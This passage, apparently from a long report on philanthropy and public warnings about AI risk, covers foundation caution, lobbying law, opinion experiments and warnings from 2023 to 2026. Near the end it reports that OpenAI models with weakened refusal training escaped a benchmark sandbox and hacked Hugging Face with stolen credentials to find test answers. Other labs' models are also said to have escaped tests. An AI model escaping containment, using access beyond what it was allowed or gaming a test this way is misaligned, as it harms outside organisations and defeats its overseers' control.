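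The effective altruism label may put off funders on both sides of American politics. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, 75% were white and nearly 69% were men. Conservative foundations might object to the members' politics, and foundations that work on racial or gender equality to their demographics. By September 2026 senior Pentagon officials were attacking the movement by name, which gave nervous boards another reason to avoid it.

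Open Philanthropy changed its name in 2025, officially to show that it now serves many donors. That year donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna committed more than $200 million to its initiatives. Forbes India says this money helped to start funds for reducing lead poisoning and promoting economic growth. These donors were willing to give through an organisation with roots in effective altruism, but this doesn't show that they wanted to fund AI safety.

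A foundation can also avoid the label by supporting universities and established think tanks, as Hewlett has done.

### Endowments and donors invested in AI

Most foundations fund their work from investments, and a foundation that owns a broad range of American shares owns part of the AI industry. Suppose it has a $1 billion endowment with 40% in US shares, and a third of that 40% is in companies that depend heavily on AI. It then has about $133 million invested in those companies. If new regulation cut the value of their shares by 10%, the foundation would lose about $13 million.

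A single foundation's grants are very unlikely to move share prices, so protecting its investments seems a weak reason to avoid funding critics of AI. A more plausible reason is that staff may not want to annoy a founder who made a fortune in technology or a trustee who runs an investment firm. Outsiders would not hear about grants that staff decided not to propose.

However, some of the donors with the largest stakes in AI also pay for work on its dangers. Forbes India estimated Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in Anthropic at $500 million in November 2025. Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, saying it wanted to help the company keep its ethical commitments. Omidyar also supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Owning AI shares hasn't kept these donors out of the field,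 though it may influence which companies they are willing to criticise.

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer stand to gain personally from their stake, but their philanthropy will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

Such holdings may do more to limit donors' means than their willingness to give. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI, and asks how likely the leading companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft would have guessed more than 10%. Chen had only about five commenters, so the guess is a sign of concern among grantmakers but a weak forecast.

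### Fear of looking alarmist or partisan

A foundation's name appears on its grantees' reports, and trustees may have to defend what a grantee says. A programme officer who proposes a grant to reduce the risk of human extinction may sound eccentric to colleagues who work on problems such as school meals. The subject has become easier to raise now that ordinary people worry about it too. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

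Foundations have a more lasting worry about seeming partisan. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) presented its grants as part of a practical, "non-ideological" approach to AI. It funds both the Hoover Institution, whose director, Condoleezza Rice, was secretary of state under a Republican president, and the AI Now Institute, which criticises the AI industry. A foundation that funds such different groups can discuss dangers from AI without seeming to side with either party.

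Good Ventures, for example, has publicly explained some of its limits. In 2024 it decided to leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, including the welfare of farmed invertebrates and wild animals. By default it would add no new causes in the near term. It said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, ones they believed in and had time for.

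Many people in effective altruism thought that Good Ventures was protecting its reputation. Moskovitz disagreed on the movement's online forum, writing that he cared about what he was responsible for and didn't want to wake up to find he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. This is a reason to avoid some grants even if they never become public, so hiding the donor's name wouldn't solve the problem.

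Good Ventures is reluctant to fund some conservative groups on AI policy, though the limits of this reluctance are fuzzy and it funds programmes that regularly work with Republicans. Coefficient Giving's staff look for other donors for such groups, and say they have run short of promising projects more often than of money. Critics reply that few people will start a conservative AI group if they expect the field's largest donor to turn them down. Both could be right, because funders receive no applications from groups that were never started.

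### What US law allows

Legal advice can make a board even more cautious. The law is not among the common answers in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's survey, so it is unknown how often it deters foundations. The law restricts lobbying and election campaigning, but it still allows foundations to do a great deal to warn the public.

US tax rules depend on the type of organisation. A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company, while a public charity normally raises money from a wider range of sources. Both fall under section 501(c)(3), and donors can deduct gifts to either from their taxable income. Section 501(c)(4) covers social welfare organisations, which include many campaign groups.

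| | Private foundation | Public charity | 501(c)(4) organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors can deduct gifts | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Research and public education | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Lobbying | Taxed so heavily that it is effectively banned | Allowed within limits | No limit if it serves the group's purpose |
| Supporting candidates for office | Banned | Banned | Allowed, but not as the main activity |

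A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a tax of 20% of the amount. A manager who knowingly approved the payment can owe another 5%, up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the mistake, it owes a further 100%.

Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation. A message to a legislator counts if it takes a side on a specific bill or proposal. A message to the public generally counts only if it also urges people to act, for instance by printing a senator's phone number. Paid mass advertising shortly before a vote on a well-known bill can count even without such an appeal.

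Saying that AI could help terrorists make a virus is therefore not lobbying, but telling people to call their senator and demand a yes vote on an AI testing bill is. Commenting on a regulator's draft rules isn't lobbying, because those rules aren't legislation. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent does count as legislation once negotiations have begun, so campaigning for a particular AI treaty could be lobbying before anyone has signed it.

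A foundation may also pay for nonpartisan analysis, even if it supports a bill. The analysis has to present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. It can't directly urge readers to contact legislators, and it can't be sent only to people on one side. This exception is useful for AI policy, where an honest study of a testing requirement may well conclude that it is a good or a bad idea. A foundation can also give technical advice to a legislative committee that asks for it in writing.

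Public charities can do some lobbying. By default, it must not be a "substantial part" of their work, but the law doesn't give an exact figure. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. They may then spend up to 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. They can use no more than a quarter of this allowance to urge the public to contact legislators.

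A private foundation can give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for lobbying. The charity decides how to spend the money, within its own limit on lobbying, and the foundation doesn't owe the tax on lobbying expenditures even if some of the grant goes to lobbying.

A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without a spending limit. A private foundation may fund one for research or education, but it must vet the group beforehand, prohibit it in writing from using the grant for lobbying, and collect reports on how the money is spent. A rich individual can give without these conditions but gets no tax deduction. Donors who want to change laws therefore have a reason to give some of their money personally rather than through their foundation.

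### A lawful grant for a public warning

Suppose a public charity that spends $2 million a year wants to run a $500,000 film project about AI and biological weapons. Research, filming and screenings cost $420,000, and the other $80,000 pays for advertisements asking viewers to tell their senators to vote for a named bill.

A private foundation that wants to warn the public can give the charity up to $420,000, the part of the budget that isn't for lobbying. It should keep a copy of the charity's signed budget and not agree, even verbally, that its money will pay for the advertisements. The film doesn't mention the bill, so it isn't lobbying and doesn't need the exception for nonpartisan analysis. The charity should still support the film's claims with evidence, because unsupported opinion may not qualify as education under tax law.

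The $80,000 has to come from other donors, and the charity also has to check its own limit. If it has chosen the numerical rule, it can spend up to $250,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000), of which a quarter, $62,500, can go on appeals to the public. The advertisements would exceed that limit by $17,500, and the charity would owe a 25% tax on the excess, or $4,375. It could lose its charitable status if it repeatedly exceeded its limits by large amounts. It could avoid both the tax and this risk by cutting its spending on the advertisements to $62,500, or by having a sister 501(c)(4) group pay for them with donations that aren't tax-deductible.

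The foundation has therefore paid for almost the whole warning without paying for any lobbying. A general-support grant would be simpler and give the charity more freedom, but the foundation couldn't require the charity to make the film.

### The UK and the EU

England and Wales have no separate lobbying tax for private foundations. Charity Commission guidance lets any charity, including a grantmaking foundation, campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose. Political activity can't be the charity's only continuing activity, and the charity can't support a party or candidate. A foundation there concerned with public safety could therefore pay for advertisements urging people to write to their MP about a bill on AI. An American private foundation would owe the lobbying tax if it did the same. Extra rules on campaign spending apply before elections in England and Wales.

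Charity law varies among EU member states. In 2019 Germany's highest tax court ruled that the political campaigns of Attac, a network critical of globalisation, went beyond what German charitable status allows. The ruling gives German foundations more reason to keep grants for warnings about AI close to research and education.

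## Experiments on how warnings change opinion

Public warnings about AI may not change anyone's mind. Researchers and campaign groups have tested whether they do by showing people messages about AI and then asking for their views. In the strongest tests, they assign people to messages at random, so later differences between the groups probably come from the messages rather than from who read them.

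A warning might make people more concerned about AI, lead them to rank it higher among political issues, make them say they are willing to act, or get them to sign a petition or change their vote. None of these effects guarantees the next. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely did not name AI in their top two. Persuading more people that AI is dangerous could therefore put very little extra pressure on politicians.

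### Whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms

The most direct test of the distraction claim comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they describe three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They name no funder in the main text of the article.

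Three groups each read five headlines and their opening lines on one topic, either existential risk from AI, its present harms or its benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

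The headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about it. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If warnings about existential risk distracted individuals from present harms, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Statistically significant after correction? |
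|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Seriousness | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Seriousness | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

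The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction a few would probably look significant by chance. The only result that supports the distraction claim is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, and it didn't recur in the larger third one. Judging by the third experiment's reported p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

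This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people take present harms less seriously. But people's attention is more limited than their concern, and rating scales don't make them choose between dangers. Someone can rate both nine out of ten and still read about only one. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her wording fits the evidence better, especially since experiments on individuals can't establish what regulators and funders do.

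### What a longer warning can change

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, June 2026) describes an experiment in which some participants received seven or eight pages of frightening material, called the "Doomsday" packet. It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of AI models attempting blackmail in simulated tests. The US National Science Foundation and a South Korean government grant supported the research.

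The main experiment tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. It made little difference. The researchers included the Doomsday packet to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, and it did. Among the 97 Americans who read it, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32.

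These are changes within one group. Four other groups read neutral articles about AI and answered the same questions, and their ratings rose slightly on both measures. Doomsday readers ended up about half a point more negative than these groups about AI's effect on society and about safety testing.

The Doomsday packet may have made readers more afraid of humans losing control of AI, even though they agreed slightly less with statements about this after reading it than before. The researchers used different statements each time, and the later ones were more extreme, such as the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the neutral groups, but by only 0.14 among Doomsday readers. Hou and colleagues analysed only the change within the Doomsday group and called the result inconclusive.

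The researchers paid participants $16.50 and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. The results therefore apply to people who read a long warning carefully, and few people scrolling past an advertisement will do that.

Experts may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI, each randomly assigned one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, and none of the readings changed their views significantly.

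Only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The ERA Fellowship, a research programme in Cambridge that trains people in AI safety, funded the study. Karnofsky had feared in 2016 that publicity would turn AI researchers against the subject. Field's participants became slightly more concerned, if their views changed at all, but a few minutes of private reading is very different from years of alarming headlines about one's own profession.

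### Which dangers people say would make them act

A campaign group may care more about whether people will act than whether they worry. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

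Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high score. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

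These scores rank jobs first and existential risk last, but without a control group they don't show whether any of the messages made people more likely to act. Choosing a message in a survey also takes much less effort than contacting a politician. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. That is a serious problem for the claim that messages about jobs mobilise people best.

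The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, all of which run or advise campaigns, so a result that favours campaigns about everyday harms may be convenient for them. But they also accept that AI could cause human extinction and want policies to prevent it, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about extinction look weak.

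A British study had a similar result. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest and campaigning, published a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 adults. Participants read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. Human extinction was the least mobilising subject, scoring 14 out of 100, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The two studies used different methods in different countries and agree on the lowest theme, which makes the ranking more believable, though both rely on what people say they would do.

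It is less clear why warnings about extinction do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and take little interest in dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they did not test these explanations. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, asked people why they rejected a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, 22% said it was not a threat yet and only 3% mentioned science fiction.

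Many objectors rejected the comparison with nuclear war, but some of them still wanted AI controlled. A campaign could leave out the comparison and still warn about AI. But people don't always know why a message fails to persuade them, and those who avoid thinking about death are unlikely to say so in a survey.

Making a distant danger vivid may not help much either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested this with 1,654 parents, some of whom read a letter from an imagined person living with the consequences of climate change, in some cases the reader's own child. The letters did not increase support for climate policies or willingness to donate compared with a factual report. The report may itself have had an effect, so the study shows only that the letters had no measurable effect beyond the report's.

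### How counterarguments change the result

Outside an experiment, people who hear a warning about AI usually hear somebody dispute it too. Katja Grace and Nathan Young found by accident that this matters while running four small polls, with about 570 Americans in total, for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) reports the results. Grace and Young called the work "small and scrappy", did it partly out of curiosity, and named no outside funder.

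Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument, and people lowered their estimates much more often than they raised them, even though many said they found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds. In the rounds with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them.

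The main round, with 500 people, included no counterarguments. About 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. Even without opposition, the arguments had very little effect. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates roughly one time in 15.

The contrast between the rounds is too large for chance to explain easily. But AI Impacts didn't randomly assign counterarguments within a round, so something else that differed between the rounds could have contributed. A better test would randomly assign people to see the warning alone, the warning with an objection, or the warning with an objection and a reply.

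One of the eleven arguments was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People found it the third most compelling. One reader of the post on LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about AI, pointed out that it may well be a compelling argument about music, so its high score doesn't mean that people saw it as a reason to fear extinction. Campaigners therefore shouldn't assume that an argument people rate as compelling will also persuade them about the risk.

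The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, although public warnings rely on it heavily. The argument was that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%. A commenter suggested that people who had started with a higher estimate lowered it towards the experts' figure. If so, they may have understood the argument, and it would be a mistake to count their lower estimates as a failure.

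### Real incidents and the order of messages

The American research firm Engagious tested a longer script in two rounds of sessions, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned dials as they listened to show their reactions moment by moment.

According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective script began with present harms such as job loss and harm to children, moved to a recent incident and then to possible catastrophes, and ended with specific regulations. In July the script had cited Musk, Altman and Amodei to support its warning about catastrophe, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

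For August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's model escaping a test environment and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that participants no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering, and that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

Its summary leaves out the number of participants, their dial scores and the client's name, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or who commissioned the test. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The Hugging Face story may explain most of the improvement, but only a test that changed nothing else could establish this.

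The dial test results could be compatible with the finding that extinction is the weakest subject. Trippenbach and colleagues tested single short messages, while Engagious tested a script that first prepared people for the idea of catastrophe with familiar problems and a real event. A campaign might therefore do badly if it mentions extinction in its first line, but much better if it does so ten minutes later.

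The participants also supported the six regulations in the script, such as requiring AI companies to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A funder that only wants to build support for those rules might not need to persuade people that AI could kill everyone.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's answers to the same survey before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

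The average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
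|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event's apparently greater effect on newcomers may be due to when the organisers asked about familiarity. They asked only at the end, when people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they had known little beforehand. The expert row is based on two people.

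The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the talk. People who have just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker may feel they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

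Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, but still say their results show that one event can measurably change people's views. Another reason for caution is that the speaker was a co-author, though a larger study run by somebody else would still have most of the same weaknesses. A simple remedy would be to offer more tickets than there are seats, allocate the seats by lottery, and survey winners and losers a month later.

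### What a funder would still need to know

The right measure of success depends on why a funder wants to warn the public. A funder that believes people have a right to know about the danger should care whether they understand it accurately. Most of these studies measure only whether people become more worried, so a warning that exaggerated the danger would count as a success. The median estimate after the Harvard event was 70%, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The researchers may have been too optimistic, and people at the Harvard event had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Still, none of these studies reports whether people who had heard a warning could say how much the experts disagree.

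A funder that wants new laws faces a different problem, because most people already say they want them. In *The AI Safety Majority*, an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and Republicans and Democrats differed by only five points. The institute campaigns for such rules, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true figure may be lower. But support is already so high that a warning can't increase it much, so it would have to make the issue more important to voters instead.

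Hoes and Gilardi measured whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development and how important they thought other social problems were. Their main article doesn't report either result, so funders can learn very little about these effects from the published results. The data are public, and a funder could pay a statistician to analyse them for much less than the cost of a new experiment.

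It is also unknown how long the effects last. The Zurich researchers, the Harvard organisers, and Hou and colleagues all asked for opinions in the same sitting as the warning, and Field lists the lack of a follow-up as a weakness of his study. A half-point change could disappear by the following week, or it could grow if people hear the same warning from friends and newspapers.

To test whether a film raises AI's salience, a funder could randomly assign people to watch either that film or one on another subject, wait a month, and ask them to name the most important political issues without mentioning AI first. If 6% would normally name AI, the study would need about 2,550 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. If half dropped out during the month, the funder would have to recruit about 10,200 people, slightly fewer than took part in the Zurich experiments.

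Researchers could use the same study to count how many people follow a link to write to their representative, and to check whether the film makes supporters of one party more hostile to regulation. Effects on votes are harder to measure, because ballots are secret and a single issue rarely decides an election. A funder could run advertisements in randomly chosen districts and compare the results with those in other districts, but it would probably need a large number of districts to detect any difference.

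None of these studies measured whether warnings change how legislators vote or what AI companies do, which are the changes most AI safety funders ultimately want. A message that persuades one senator could succeed even if it fails with almost everyone else who sees it, but it would look like a failure in a survey of a thousand ordinary people.

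## Public warnings from 2023 to 2026 and what followed

Actual warnings give some evidence of how newspapers, voters and legislators react when a warning appears among other news. Groups that depend on donors issued four prominent warnings between 2023 and 2025. In 2026 the alarm came mainly from the AI companies, first when their models hacked other organisations and then when their staff spoke out.

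### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk, an early donor to the institute, signed it. By then the institute had received a much larger gift from Vitalik Buterin, in cryptocurrency worth about $665 million when he gave it in 2021.

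No leading laboratory paused. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, complained that Congress had done nothing since the letter, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026).

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit with funding from Open Philanthropy, published a much shorter warning on 30 May 2023. Its signatories said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't propose a law or a pause, which probably made it easier for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign. The Guardian (Abdul, 2023, *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts*) and the Washington Post (Verma, 2023, *AI poses 'Risk of Extinction', say experts*) covered it the same day.

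Britain responded fastest, although neither the British nor the US government stopped anyone from training a larger model. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said his government was looking at the warning carefully, and about a week later he announced the AI Safety Summit held that November. But he had already discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, so the statement may only have strengthened an existing interest. In the United States, President Joe Biden issued an order in October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

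### The book and the statement of 2025

Talk of an AI apocalypse had become less fashionable by September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the donor-funded Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wanted governments to ban superintelligence development worldwide. The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* treated the truth of the book's main claim as the only question that mattered. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismissed the argument as "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

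Representative Brad Sherman of California held the book up at a hearing and recommended it. He had given a speech about the dangers of superintelligence in 2007, so the book didn't need to persuade him, although his recommendation is sometimes taken as proof that it worked. It did give him something to show his colleagues.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. No government adopted the ban.

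California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risk around this time. The laws require developers of the most advanced models to set up a framework for managing risk and to report safety breaches to the state, according to The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*. The book and the statement could not have led to either law, because both legislatures had passed their bills before the book came out.

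By the spring of 2026 campaigners were putting more effort into reaching mass audiences. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, had decided that there was plenty of research but too few people explaining it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that April that he had appeared in a viral video with Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about superhuman AI. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

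### The hacking incidents and the September warnings

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it didn't know whose agent was responsible. Five days later OpenAI admitted responsibility. It had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

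For the test, OpenAI had weakened the training that makes its models refuse hacking requests. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that limited their internet access and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other flaws. Common Dreams noted that the models were carrying out a task people had given them. The break-in was therefore evidence that OpenAI couldn't contain its models, but not that the models were trying to cause harm.

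Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations, according to Rep. Greg Casar's office. No donor had to pay for this publicity, because Hugging Face was reporting a crime against itself and the AI companies were admitting embarrassing failures.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

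Coxon had spent three years at the two companies, including only four months at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left two months before he could have kept any of his shares. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of raising the company's value. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was predicting what the race would lead to, not revealing a hidden accident.

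The warning spread further because Coxon's former colleagues agreed with it. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that researchers may use such a figure to express great uncertainty, whereas most people compare it with the risk they would accept from an aeroplane.

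Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Musk and Sam Altman quickly supported him. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that in July Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI and Meta had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement which said that society might need the option to buy time and that competition made it hard for one company to slow down alone.

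*Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have wanted a slowdown for financial reasons, because they were spending money so fast.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action in the days after Coxon's posts. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found much less urgency among the Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

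President Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called the warnings a hoax. The essay had won over Amodei's two best-known rivals but not Trump, who had the most power to organise the slowdown Amodei wanted.

Investigators could act without a new law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mowshowitz. These actions are easier to connect with the incidents than anything in Congress, because the investigators were asking about the incidents.

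California also enacted a new AI law on 9 September, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. Coxon doesn't deserve credit for the law, because legislators can't have written and passed it within a day of his posts.

### Opinion changed less than salience

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

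| Date of survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
| December 2022 | 38% |
| July and August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |

Concern rose by 14 points in about eight months. Both of the 2023 warnings came during those months, but so did the release of GPT-4, Hinton's departure from Google and most people's first experience of ChatGPT. Concern then hardly changed over the next two years, although campaigners kept issuing warnings and the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT roughly doubled. This counts against any simple claim that more publicity or more personal use makes people more worried.

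However, Pew's question is a crude measure of what the campaigners were trying to change, because someone who fears extinction and someone annoyed by their bank's chatbot can give the same answer.

Other pollsters have asked about superintelligence directly. In a poll the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. In September 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, cited a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25% opposed it, according to WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). The questions differed, so the six-point gap doesn't show that support grew. But both polls suggest that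 most Americans already favoured strict limits before any model hacked Hugging Face.

AI's importance to voters rose much more suddenly. David Shor, a Democratic pollster whose figures Mowshowitz published after Coxon's resignation, said it had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same research, 80% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within ten years, and 64% that it could threaten humanity's survival.

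### From a book to a bill

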